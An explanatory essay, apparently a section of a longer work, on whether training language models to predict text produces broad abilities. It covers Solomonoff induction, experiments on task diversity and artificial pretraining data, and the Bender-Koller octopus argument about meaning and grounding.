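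Because prediction and compression are equivalent, any compressor can be used as a predictor, but not every compressor contains much knowledge. The same paper turned gzip, a common compression program, into a predictor by giving higher probability to whatever gzip could store in less space. Its completions of partial photographs were much noisier than Chinchilla's. The argument for general ability depends on compressing varied text extremely well.

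### The ideal predictor

Ray Solomonoff described in 1964 what the best possible compressor and predictor would look like. Solomonoff induction combines the predictions of every program that could generate a forecast. Each program q starts with a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so a program that is one bit longer gets half the weight. The probability of a text x is the weighted sum:

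S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × q(x)

As the text comes in, the programs that have predicted it well make up a growing share of the sum. Because S(x) is at least as large as any one term in the sum, the total loss of Solomonoff's predictor can exceed that of program q by at most ℓ(q) bits. If a program of 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte, predicts some kind of text perfectly, Solomonoff's predictor will lose at most 8,000 bits in total on that text, even if it runs to trillions of tokens. If some short program predicts the text better by using knowledge of arithmetic, French or the habits of tigers, the ideal predictor will eventually do at least about as well as that program.

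Rathmanner and Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), argue that this follows both Occam, who preferred simple explanations, and Epicurus, who kept every explanation that fits the observations. But no computer can run it. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof that no computer program can be a universal predictor. Given any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence of 0s and 1s by always writing the digit to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. A simple program can produce this sequence by running the predictor and choosing each digit by that rule. Yet the predictor loses at least one bit on every digit and never improves.

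Nobody expects ordinary writing to contain sequences like that, so the proof does little to weaken the case for text prediction. Sterkenburg's more important objection is to the claim, sometimes made, that large neural networks approximate Solomonoff's ideal. The ideal's definition depends on a choice of programming language, and for any predictor, there is a language that makes it count as an approximation. Calling a particular network an approximation therefore doesn't explain why it does well. Every real learning method works on some kinds of data and fails on others, and researchers have to find out which.

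### The last page of a detective novel

Sutskever made the case without mathematics in a conversation with Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive. According to NVIDIA's page *AI Opener* (2023), they spoke the day after GPT-4 launched. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he describes a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and says he will reveal who committed the crime, "and that person's name is". Sutskever argues that a reader has to have followed the plot to predict the next word, and that better predictions go with better understanding.

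The website If Anyone Builds It makes the same point with the example of a recorded interview in which a physics professor thinks silently before answering a student. The transcript contains only the answer, but a model would have to work out what those thoughts led to in order to predict it accurately the first time it appears. Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel in a 2023 interview that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token".

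The novel is a good example because all the information useful for predicting the name is in the clues, perhaps hundreds of pages before the final sentence. But a predictor has easier ways to improve its guess. It can favour the character whom nobody has suspected, or it may have seen a review that gives away the ending. If there are eight equally likely suspects, solving the crime saves log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Spread over a novel of 100,000 tokens, that is 0.00003 bits per token. Knowing the culprit would also help to predict the confession that follows, but the saving would still be small compared with what a model could gain from learning spelling, grammar and the author's favourite phrases.

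The argument depends on how well the system predicts, because a system could skip clues and still predict fairly well, though not perfectly. In the same conversation, when Huang asked whether predicting the next word teaches reasoning, Sutskever answered that it remained to be seen how far the basic network would go, and that reliability was the biggest obstacle. In November 2025 he told Patel it was confusing that models did so well on hard tests but could still repeat themselves like a much weaker system. Those models had also been through later training, so their failures aren't a clean test of pure prediction.

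In both examples, the predictor has to match a person who knew the answer. Text can also record things its writers didn't understand, such as the course of a new disease in a doctor's notes. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* points out that predicting those notes can be harder than writing them.

### How much is addition worth?

An example shows how much an ability might improve a model's predictions. Suppose that once in every 10,000 tokens of training text, a model has to predict the last three digits of the sum of two numbers. A model that can't add will spread its probability evenly over the 1,000 possible answers and lose log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, while a model that can add will lose almost nothing.

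Averaged over all the text, the saving is 10 bits divided by 10,000, or 0.001 bits per token, which would be too small to see on a graph of the loss during training. But Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10 trillion tokens. The sum would come up about a billion times in that text, so knowing how to add would save about 10 billion bits. A batch of a million tokens would contain about 100 sums, so nearly every training step would push the model slightly towards getting them right. The model could also make part of the saving before it had fully learned to add, because getting just the final digit right saves log₂ 10, or about 3.3, of the 10 bits.

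A model could learn to predict the last three digits of a sum by memorising every answer. Those digits depend only on the last three digits of the two numbers, so there are 1,000 × 1,000, or a million, pairs. At 10 bits an answer, the table would need 10 million bits, a little over a megabyte. The method children learn at school takes much less space. It needs a result for each pair of single digits, with and without a carried 1, which makes 200 entries of less than 5 bits each. Adding the instructions for moving from column to column, a few thousand bits might be enough.

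The benefit of either method far outweighs the space it takes up. Oxford AIGI estimates that GPT-4 can store roughly 30 trillion bits, and the table would take up about one three-millionth of that. The usual loss formula also doesn't penalise a model for the space its methods take up, so on sums it has already memorised, a model with the table scores exactly as well as a model with the rule.

The rule does better than the table on sums the model hasn't seen. The first billion tokens would contain 100,000 sums, which can cover at most a tenth of the million pairs. After that, a model that relied on the table would still have to guess on most new sums, while one with the rule would get them right. The rule's advantage grows with longer numbers. A table for the last six digits would need a trillion entries of about 20 bits each, which would fill two-thirds of GPT-4's estimated capacity, but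 the rule would only have to run through three more columns.

None of this shows that gradient descent will find the rule. Keeping only the last three digits of a sum is the same as adding on a clock with 1,000 hours. The small transformer that learned to add on a clock with 113 hours found a general method, though a stranger one than the school method. But it was trained only on that task. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay the blogger Gwern wrote after the release of GPT-3 in 2020, estimates that a neural network could store tens of thousands of memorised sums in the space an algorithm for addition would take. If so, a model that is trained on only a few sums would do better to memorise them.

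### Trivial detail and rare skills

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that a lower loss makes a model more intelligent, since 0.001 bits is so little. The blog post *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* argues that training on prediction makes a model learn indiscriminately. It accepts that the model forms abstractions, but says they are about everything in the data, including much that nobody cares about.

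The post's main example is a model that learns to predict the moves in every recorded game of chess. It would learn to play both well and badly, and to choose the openings that were fashionable in each game's decade. The records run to several gigabytes, while the chess engine Stockfish fits into 3 or 4 megabytes, so the author estimates that the data contains at least a thousand times as much information as anyone needs to win. People throw most information away. A seven-year-old who sees a calculus problem ignores it rather than trying to memorise the symbols. The author expects the loss to keep falling while useful abilities level off, and predicts that new models trained this way will barely improve at complex games unlike any in their data.

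The objection is right about the loss formula, which has no term for importance. A reduction of 0.001 bits per token counts the same whether the model achieved it by learning to add or by learning which websites leave out their commas. A drop in average loss therefore doesn't show which of these the model learned.

Other parts of the argument are weaker. Predicting a strong player's moves requires finding strong moves, so the chess model has to learn the knowledge that people want. That knowledge competes for space with everything else the model learns, but space may not be the main problem, since 30 trillion bits would hold about a million copies of Stockfish. The post also cites the "no free lunch" theorem to argue that getting better at some problems always means getting worse at others. As Sterkenburg explains, such results show that every learning method needs assumptions that suit some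 situations and not others. Written text isn't an arbitrary collection of problems, so a method can do well on nearly all of it in exchange for doing badly on sequences that nobody writes. Chinchilla, for example, couldn't compress random data at all.

The post concludes that these models will keep failing on "novel, difficult problems". Since then, an AI system has solved the unit distance problem, an open question in geometry. According to AGI Friday, it did so by applying an idea from a different subfield. The post was therefore too pessimistic about systems that start from next-token training, but it might still be right about base models, because later training could have supplied what next-token training had not. In reply to a commenter, the author agreed that enough data and computing power could overcome the inefficiency, though he suspected, but couldn't prove, that this would be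 very hard.

Gwern's essay answers the objection by describing what a model still has to learn at each stage. A model that guesses characters at random has a loss of 8 bits per character. Matching the frequencies of letters and spaces lowers this to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to between 3 and 4. Below about 2 bits, the sentences begin to make sense, and further gains get smaller and harder. In "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", picking "he" or "she" at random adds 1 bit of loss over 73 characters, or less than 0.02 bits per character. Mistakes such as describing a character as alive ten sentences after their death add far less than that. The essay argues that as the easy patterns run out, the remaining gains increasingly require common sense and logic.

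That is plausible for some of what remains, but a great deal of it must be shallow. Telephone numbers, obscure surnames and the scores of minor football matches are also hard to predict, and logic doesn't help with them. The newsletter Interconnects argues more modestly that a small drop in the loss can be disproportionately valuable, because the last few tokens a model gets wrong may determine whether it solves a hard problem. This explains why a tiny improvement might matter so much to users, but it doesn't mean that training favors that improvement over another of the same size.

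A better answer comes from work on the order in which models learn. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model's knowledge and skills come in separate chunks, which they call quanta, and that models learn them roughly in order of how often the text calls for them. Suppose that the text calls for the k-th most common skill with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), and that every missing skill costs the same amount each time. A model that has learned the first n skills then still has a loss, above the unavoidable minimum, of about:

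Σ (k > n) k^−(α+1) ∝ n^−α

The average loss falls along a smooth power law even though the model gains each skill abruptly. If α is 1, learning twice as many skills halves the remaining loss. Michaud and his co-authors tentatively found that the frequencies of skills in a real language model fit a power law. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites later researchers who split the loss by groups of examples and found sudden breakthroughs that the average had hidden.

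On this account, rare skills come late, as the sceptic says, but they do come if the model and the data keep growing. The account also implies that general skills have an advantage over trivia, because they help predict text on many subjects. Suppose a fact about one minor chess player helps predict one token in a billion. Keeping track of who is alive might help in a thousand kinds of text, from obituaries to crime reports, with each kind contributing one token in 100 million. Together that makes one token in 100,000, so the skill is 10,000 times as useful for prediction as the fact.

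The model is a simplification. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that it predicts well how the loss falls as models get larger, but usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls during training. The order of learning may also depend on which skills build on others. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that repeating the same text adds no new rare skills, so the supply of fresh text limits what a model can learn as much as its size does. The blog post *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) attributes the regular fall in loss mainly to the data, because natural data contains ever rarer features, whose frequencies follow a power law. If that is right, a model has to learn a very large number of patterns before it reaches the rarest skills, and nobody knows in advance where in that order a particular kind of reasoning will come.

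### Perfect and nearly perfect prediction

A predictor's expected loss reaches its minimum, the entropy of the text, only if its probabilities match the true ones for everything the text might contain. A perfect predictor of human writing would therefore have to get sums right and identify the murderers in detective stories as well as the clues allow.

A system that predicts text has to handle most passages by applying what it learned from others, because there are too many possible passages to store. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible passages of just 20 tokens, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A table of every possible passage would work in principle, but it could not be built. This is the strongest reason to expect good prediction to involve something more general than memory.

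Nearly perfect prediction guarantees much less. In the addition example, a model could come within 0.001 bits per token of perfect prediction without being able to add. Gwern came to believe that prediction would lead to general intelligence because of what GPT-3 could do. He called the theoretical argument "logically impeccable" but unconvincing on its own, since prediction might have failed in several ways. Learning logic from text might require more text than exists, the models might be too small or have the wrong architecture, or they might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. The theory shows what a perfect predictor would need to know. How much of that a model learns through gradient descent depends on the text, the model and the length of training, and researchers can only find out by testing trained models on the specific tokens and tasks where an ability makes a difference.

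## Which kinds of data make a predictor broad, and which leave it narrow?

A transformer trained on records of Othello games can only predict moves, while the same kind of network trained on web pages may learn to translate, answer questions and add. Both are trained with the same loss formula, so the data is the most obvious explanation for the difference.

OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 (2020), with 175 billion, were early examples of broad predictors. Both were base models, and OpenAI didn't train them separately for the tasks it tested. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3 its tasks as ordinary text, often with some worked examples, and let it continue the text. Its parameters stayed fixed, so it could learn from the examples only in context.

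With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got two-digit additions right every time, three-digit additions 80% of the time and five-digit additions about 9% of the time. OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test and found only 17, so GPT-3 had probably not memorised most of the answers. GPT-2 correctly answered about 4% of questions that people had typed into Google, while GPT-3 answered about 30% when given examples. In translating French to English, GPT-2 scored 11.5 and GPT-3 scored 39.2 on a standard 100-point measure of overlap with human translations.

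Newer models have long surpassed these figures, but most have also been through post-training, so GPT-2 and GPT-3 are cleaner evidence about prediction alone. However, GPT-3 still struggled on some tests, and its developers warned that training on so much of the web caused methodological problems with others.

### Why variety might force general methods

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern explains GPT-3's breadth by starting from the claim that "neural nets are lazy". On this account, a large network contains a vast number of competing partial solutions for predicting the data. Those that memorise examples or rely on superficial cues are the easiest to learn, so they dominate early in training. If the data is small or repetitive, they continue to dominate. On a web-sized collection of text, more general methods eventually predict better, much as a rule for adding works for more numbers than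 a table of sums.

Gwern then applies the same reasoning to learning itself. Text contains many procedures that differ slightly from one document to the next, and learning each one separately is inefficient. A method for working out the current procedure from the context would cover all of them. That would explain why GPT-3 could learn from examples in a prompt even though nobody designed it to. Gwern guesses that GPT-2 was too small, or trained too briefly, to learn such a method.

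According to the essay, a very common problem gets its own solution, and a very rare one gets memorised if the model learns it at all. The problems useful for making a model broad are in between, "similar but not too similar" to others. Gwern's best example comes from CoinRun, a video game that generates its levels automatically, and Procgen, the set of 16 such games it belongs to. In these games, agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels individually and got worse at others, but agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen.

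Those agents were trained with reinforcement learning, so they are evidence about variety but not about prediction. Comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3 doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because GPT-3 was 117 times as large. Isolating it requires an experiment that changes only the number of problems in the data.

### Counting the tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, did this with a problem simple enough to count. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The transformer saw a list of eight inputs, x, followed by an answer:

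y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise

It then saw another x and had to predict its y, and so on for up to 16 pairs, all with the same w. Training lowered the squared error of these predictions, as is usual when predicting a number rather than a token. The researchers drew M different lists w at random before training, and every training sequence used one of them.

There are two good ways to make these predictions. The first is lookup, in which the model remembers all M lists and works out which of them fits the pairs it has seen. Its estimate of w is a weighted average of the remembered lists:

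ŵ = Σᵢ cᵢw⁽ⁱ⁾, where cᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. A list that fits the earlier pairs badly gets almost no weight. The other way is ridge regression, which calculates w from the pairs directly:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X holds the inputs so far, y holds their answers, and I is the identity matrix. This formula contains no remembered lists, so it works equally well on a w that never came up in training. Lookup gives the lowest possible training error for any M, because it uses the fact that only M lists exist.

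With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like lookup, nearly perfect on those tasks and poor on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, it did better on new tasks than lookup could. Past a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, it solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression, which is the best any method can do.

The effect of extra data also reversed at the threshold. Raventós and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the number of training sequences without adding any tasks. Below the threshold, this made the model narrower by pushing it towards lookup, while above the threshold it brought the model closer to ridge regression. The main run had 128 million sequences, so even with 32,768 tasks, each task appeared in about 3,900 of them. The model had many chances to learn each task individually, but it learned a method that also covered tasks outside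 the training set.

This result is a problem for the toaster argument, which holds that optimisation gives a system only the abilities its score requires. Lookup would have scored slightly better in training, so the best possible score didn't require the ability to solve new tasks. A defender could answer that ridge regression was the best method gradient descent could reach. That is probably right, but it means that a system's abilities depend on which methods training can easily reach as well as on what the score rewards.

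The experiment partly supports Gwern's explanation. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, which rose when the researchers made that model wider or deeper. A model with more capacity can keep memorising for longer, so making it larger without making its data more varied can keep it narrow. But making the main model wider didn't move its threshold, which suggests that limited capacity is only part of the explanation.

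The model also needed surprisingly few training tasks, far too few to cover the space of possible tasks. When Raventós and colleagues lengthened the lists from 8 numbers to 16 and then 32, the number needed only doubled each time, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the length of the list.

All the new tasks were still regression problems of the same form, and a model that can solve all of them can't do anything else. The experiment shows how a predictor can generalize from particular tasks to a whole family of them. Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear how to divide a collection of text into tasks, so nobody can check whether the web is above or below an equivalent threshold.

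### Simple rules and complicated patterns

Data can vary in complexity as well as in the number of tasks it covers. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained each model on a single rule and compared rules whose results ranged from simple to complicated. The rules governed elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. A cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, and a rule assigns on or off to each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, rules. Some turn every row blank or repeat a short cycle. Others produce intricate structures, or patterns that look like noise.

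The researchers trained a separate GPT-2-style model on the rows produced by each selected rule, to predict them. They then replaced each model's input and output layers, trained those on a new task, and kept the rest frozen. If the frozen part had learned something useful beyond automata, the model should do better on the new task. The new tasks were an easy and a hard puzzle about coloured shapes, predicting moves in strong players' chess games, and finding the best moves in Nim, a game of removing objects from heaps.

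Models trained on more complex patterns generally did better. The correlation between complexity and performance was 0.73 for the easy puzzle, 0.39 for the hard one, 0.44 for chess and 0.63 for Nim. Performance meant how quickly the new layers reached a set accuracy on the puzzles and Nim, and final accuracy in chess. Squaring the correlations shows that complexity accounts for about half of the variation in performance on the easy puzzle, but only 15% on the hard puzzle and 19% in chess.

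Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is a "sweet spot" between order and chaos, because models trained on some chaotic rules did badly on the hard puzzle and chess. They suggest that these rules were too close to random to teach anything. This explanation needs some care because every rule completely determines the next row from the current one, however noisy the pattern looks. The evidence for a sweet spot comes from only a few rules, while the overall trend is upwards.

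A model needs only the current row and the eight-part rule to predict the next row. Yet models trained on complex patterns paid more attention to earlier rows than models trained on simple ones, with a correlation of 0.66. The researchers conjecture that this way of combining information over time is what transferred. When they shuffled the order of the rows in the training data, the models took much longer to learn the easy puzzle.

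A task with a very short description can therefore still pose a varied problem. Each of these models had only one task if we count tasks by their rules, but some learned things that helped with chess while others learned almost nothing useful.

### Learning about text from data without any words

If only variety and structure matter, data with no meaning should also prepare a model for language. Researchers have tested this with "pre-pretraining", a short stage of training on artificial data before ordinary pretraining.

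Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, first trained a model with a billion parameters on formal languages, which are sets of symbol strings defined by exact rules, such as all strings of brackets in which every opening bracket is later closed. The model then reached the same loss on English with 33% fewer tokens than it needed without this training. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, found that when the output of simple algorithms made up just 0.1% to 0.3% of the training data, models reached the same loss with 55% of the original text, 67% of the original code or 86% of the original mathematics.

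In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models on sequences that each showed a 12-by-12 grid changing over time, following a rule set by a small, randomly chosen neural network. Nearly every sequence has a new rule, so memorising rules is useless and the model has to infer the rule from the part of the sequence it has already seen. After 164 million tokens, models with up to 3 billion parameters were then trained on ordinary text, mathematics or code. Their final perplexity (2 to the power of the loss in bits) was 4% to 6% lower. A 6% drop lowers the loss by about 0.09 bits per token, nearly 90 times the reduction from learning to add in the earlier example.

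Models later trained on web text gained most from more complex automata, whose output was hard to compress, while those later trained on code gained most from simpler ones. The effect on reasoning was smaller than the effect on the loss. Given 32 attempts at each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, models first trained on automata solved 37.9%, compared with 36.6% for models without that training.

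Several later studies found that these gains are fragile. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of the automata experiments in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* and improved perplexity by 5.4%. They then changed only the size of the random numbers that the model's token representations start from, which improved the unprepared model by 9% and removed the advantage of the automata. When they gave every model the same total amount of computation, spending part of it on artificial data never gave a lower loss on text than spending it all on text, even when training only on text meant reading the same 100 million tokens repeatedly.

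Artificial data added to the ordinary training still helped models that had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage was gone by a billion tokens. Stern and colleagues' largest model had 881 million parameters, so they didn't test the 3-billion-parameter case. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, repeated the bracket experiments in six languages and three model sizes, with three runs of each setup. In their smallest models, seven of the eight English setups gained in every run. In Albanian only one did, and six others gained in some runs and lost in others, though only the random starting point differed between runs.

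*What Survives the Reset*, a study by Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), helps explain this pattern. They trained small models on English, German, Turkish or artificial data, then erased everything tied to particular words before training them on English. The models that started with a natural language still had a large advantage, with up to 45% lower perplexity after 10 million words. Most of this advantage came from an induction circuit, a mechanism that continues repeated patterns. If "a b c" has already occurred, the circuit predicts "c" the next time "b" comes up, whatever the symbols mean.

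The researchers copied this circuit, together with the model's first layer, from an English-trained model into one with random parameters. After 30 million words of training, the second model had 79% of the full head start. Copying randomly chosen parts of the same layers, with the same first layer, gave 37%. A version of the circuit that the researchers built by hand, with no parameters copied from any trained model, gave the full head start. But models that started without the circuit formed the same kind on their own after 15 to 30 million words of English, and most of the advantage then faded.

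So a model can learn something general from data with no subject matter, and part of what it learns is how to use context. Lee and colleagues also found far more of the attention components that match repeated patterns in their automata-trained models than in random ones. However, ordinary text teaches the same skill quickly, so artificial data is most useful where text is scarce. Artificial data is poor value for money at larger scales, but text is varied too, so this isn't evidence against the idea that varied data produces general methods.

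### Predicting text without having seen any

A more direct test of breadth omits training on text. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, passed random characters through randomly initialised neural networks and trained transformers to predict the output. This output is partly predictable, and some of its regularities hold for almost any data. For example, a character frequent at the start of a sequence is likely to be frequent at the end.

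Without any further training, the transformers predicted Wikipedia, a German book and computer code much better than chance. They also beat a simple statistical model that estimated the frequencies of short character sequences from the same context, and larger transformers did better on this real-world data. On most of the artificial tests, though, the simple model was at least as good. One test repeated a pattern of six random binary digits followed by the same digits in reverse, and the transformers never solved it. They had learned methods that suit a wide range of data, but they could not learn every pattern.

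In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to try to produce better artificial data. This generator writes short computer programs, and the learner, which trains only on next-token prediction, has to predict their output. Reinforcement learning rewards the generator for programs that push the learner's parameters further in the direction they have recently been moving. Rewarding difficulty, which the researchers considered first, could have rewarded programs for adding random bytes, which make the output harder to predict but teach the learner nothing.

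As the researchers used more computation on this process, the learner's loss fell smoothly on text, code, images, speech and melodies, none of which it had trained on. It also became able to learn new tasks from examples in its context. The learner improved much more slowly when the programs came from a fixed random source instead of the generator, even though the same programs were available. The choice of problems therefore mattered as well as the range of possible ones. The researchers did use some text and DNA to choose training settings, so real data had a small influence.

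Cowsik and colleagues also trained models on strings from artificial grammars, which build sentences by nesting phrases inside phrases. These models did well on language-like data and less consistently on everything else. They were broader than a model of one language but narrower than the model trained on data from all sorts of programs.

None of these learners can know that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, because nothing in their data depends on it. Breadth of method and breadth of knowledge come from different features of the data. A predictor can learn a fairly broad range of methods from random programs, but it can learn facts about the world only from data connected to those facts.

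### Predictors that stay narrow

The narrow models in these experiments were trained on the same kinds of objectives as the broad ones. The regression model trained on 64 tasks learned those tasks and little else, and the models trained on the simplest automata learned habits that were of little use elsewhere. Narrow data may also partly explain why the small transformer trained only on Wikipedia did so badly on images.

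In an essay quoted by Willison (2026), Robin Sloan observes that earlier landmarks in AI, including the Go program AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold, were each "trained for a particular purpose". Sloan writes that language models had a purpose too, but training on "towering libraries of human writing" opened up a much wider range of uses. This comparison fits the experiments, but it doesn't isolate the effect of data, because these systems also differ from language models in architecture and training.

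A predictor can also have a narrow output without using a narrow method. An Othello model whose only tokens are the 60 squares where a player can move cannot write a French sentence, however sophisticated its internal workings are. The automata models could originally output only rows of cells, yet with new input and output layers, some of them did better at chess than others. A fair test of a single-game predictor would replace those layers in the same way and measure whether the rest of the network helps with other tasks.

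The experiments suggest that a predictor's breadth depends on how many different problems its data contains, as long as the problems have something in common. A million telephone directories would contain a million problems, but knowing one town's numbers doesn't help predict the next town's, so a model could learn little beyond the format and how to copy an entry it had already seen. Noise has the same drawback. Text is much better for breadth because the same arithmetic turns up in recipes, invoices and physics papers.

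A toaster solves one problem, browning bread to the chosen shade. Slices vary in thickness and moisture, but a few adjustments handle all of them. Recording another ten million slices would add data but no new problem. In the regression experiment, more data about a few tasks made the model worse at every other task.

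## Can text alone teach a system about the world behind it?

A text predictor learns only from words, however varied the text, while people who read about toast have usually also held, smelled and burned it. Some researchers think this sets a limit that no amount of data can remove.

### The octopus on the cable

The best-known argument for such a limit is a thought experiment in Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where "NLU" stands for natural language understanding. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at finding patterns, and after a while it can predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

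The octopus manages small talk, because A expects little more than friendly, coherent replies. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how well it worked for B. The octopus has never connected the words "coconut" and "rope" with any object, so it can't build one. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say a lot. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks for help making a weapon, but the octopus can't offer any useful advice.

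The argument behind the story depends on how Bender and Koller define meaning. They use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They write this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker could intend to communicate with it. Understanding is getting from e to i. A system trained only on text is given the expressions but never the intents, so they conclude that it can't learn which ones belong together, however much text it is trained on.

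Bender and Koller give two simpler examples. In one, a model trains on all the Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub but never sees a program run, and is then asked what a program will output. In the other, a model trains on English text and, separately, on photographs, and is then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller call these tests "ridiculous" and say that this is the point, because a system that had learned what Java or English meant could pass them.

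The Java example also exposes a weakness in the argument. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what output a piece of code should give for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could learn the meaning of Java this way, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret unit tests. A next-token predictor doesn't obviously need this, because the expected output is part of the text it is trained to predict, so working out what the code does lowers the loss. Ordinary writing contains many similar pairs, such as sums followed by answers, or recipes followed by reviews of the result.

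The bear example is also less of a problem than it looks. A can see the sticks and the bear, so she needs only the right words from the octopus and can connect them to the objects herself. An octopus that had heard only small talk would not have those words, but one that had read many survival manuals might. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant. That seems right for recognising a coconut but wrong for giving advice.

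Bender and Koller also argued that adding three and five was beyond any pure language model. They had given GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" five times, and it never continued with "eight". But the same year GPT-3, also a pure predictor, got every two-digit addition in its test right. They also wrote that the octopus in their thought experiment would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies to keep producing sensible answers without meaning. But a system with a general method for adding can answer sums it has never seen.

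The claim about reference survives. The octopus couldn't pick out the coconut from a row of objects. Bender and Koller allowed for good performance on other tasks. They wrote that if a system trained only on separate texts in two languages learned to translate accurately, this would show that translation doesn't require understanding. They can then keep their claim about meaning, but only by giving up the claim that a system without meaning couldn't translate.

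Bender has since made a different criticism, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. In her view, programs that fold proteins, play chess and produce text are separate systems, "all purpose-built", and giving them one name creates the illusion of a single flexible learner. She also distinguishes several senses of generalisation. A system may work on data that its developers held back, or one type of algorithm may suit many tasks even though each trained system is specialised for one. She considers it far more problematic to seek an algorithm that learns as flexibly as people do. Her argument is a fair warning against treating a protein program's success as evidence for language models, but it applies less well to GPT-3, which translated, added and answered questions with a single set of parameters.

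Other critics accept that the models perform well but dispute how they do it. *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, a 2025 essay in The Gradient by Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student in computer science, argues that language models probably learn "bags of heuristics" for predicting tokens instead of a model of the world. People reject the grammatical but absurd sentence "The fridge is in the apple", for example, because they know how big fridges and apples are. A system that had never seen either could reject it by treating "the fridge" and "the apple" as two grammatical categories and learning a rule that allows only the second to be in the first. Spiegel conjectures that language models have memorised an enormous number of such rules, and so turned questions about meaning into questions about grammar.

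A single rule is enough to compare the sizes of two objects. But 1,000 objects form nearly 500,000 pairs, and most of those pairs never appear together in any text. Storing an approximate size for each object takes only 1,000 numbers and also covers the pairs nobody has written about. As with the table of sums, the more general method predicts more and takes less space, so training to predict favors learning something about size. Spiegel might answer that learning a number from sentences isn't the same as understanding how big a fridge is.

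### Meaning from other words

Some philosophers would say that text alone could be enough. On one view, a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words and concepts. To know what "uncle" means, someone has to know that uncles are male and that a parent's brother is one, but nobody has to point at an uncle. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) applies this view and argues that the models probably capture important aspects of meaning. It says that finding out requires examining how a model's internal states relate to each other, because knowing its training objective isn't enough to tell.

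*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) mentions some evidence that text alone can teach a system about the world. Researchers studied BERT, an early Google model that learned by filling in missing words, and found a geometric connection between its internal activity and a standard three-dimensional map of colours. BERT had never seen a colour, but the ways people write about colours were enough to reveal something about how they are arranged.

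However, relations can leave the interpretation open. Text contains many statements about left and right, such as that most people write with their right hand and that British drivers keep to the left. If the whole world were replaced by its mirror image, almost all of these statements would still be true. A system trained only on the relations could not tell which of a person's hands was the left one, but a single demonstration would settle it. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick found that language models could learn through prompting to map words for colours and directions onto a simple grounded world. Text might therefore supply most of the structure, with other data needed for only a few connections to the world.

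Another reply is that a word's reference can depend on the community that uses it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he argued that his word "elm" still referred to elms because other speakers could tell the difference. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggest in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that a language model's words might get their reference in a similar way, from the history of their use. Even if they are right, reference is little evidence of ability, since Putnam could refer to elms without being able to identify one.

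In *Language and Thought*, Rothschild (2024) sets aside the question of reference and argues that exposure to a large amount of text can unlock general reasoning by itself, because language leaves out most of the detail. Thirty seconds of very low-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, and all of *War and Peace* about 3. A system that predicts video has to predict incidental details such as the wallpaper, while one that predicts a novel gets mostly the facts that somebody thought worth recording. Rothschild's evidence is that the only AI systems that reason well across many subjects are those trained extensively on language.

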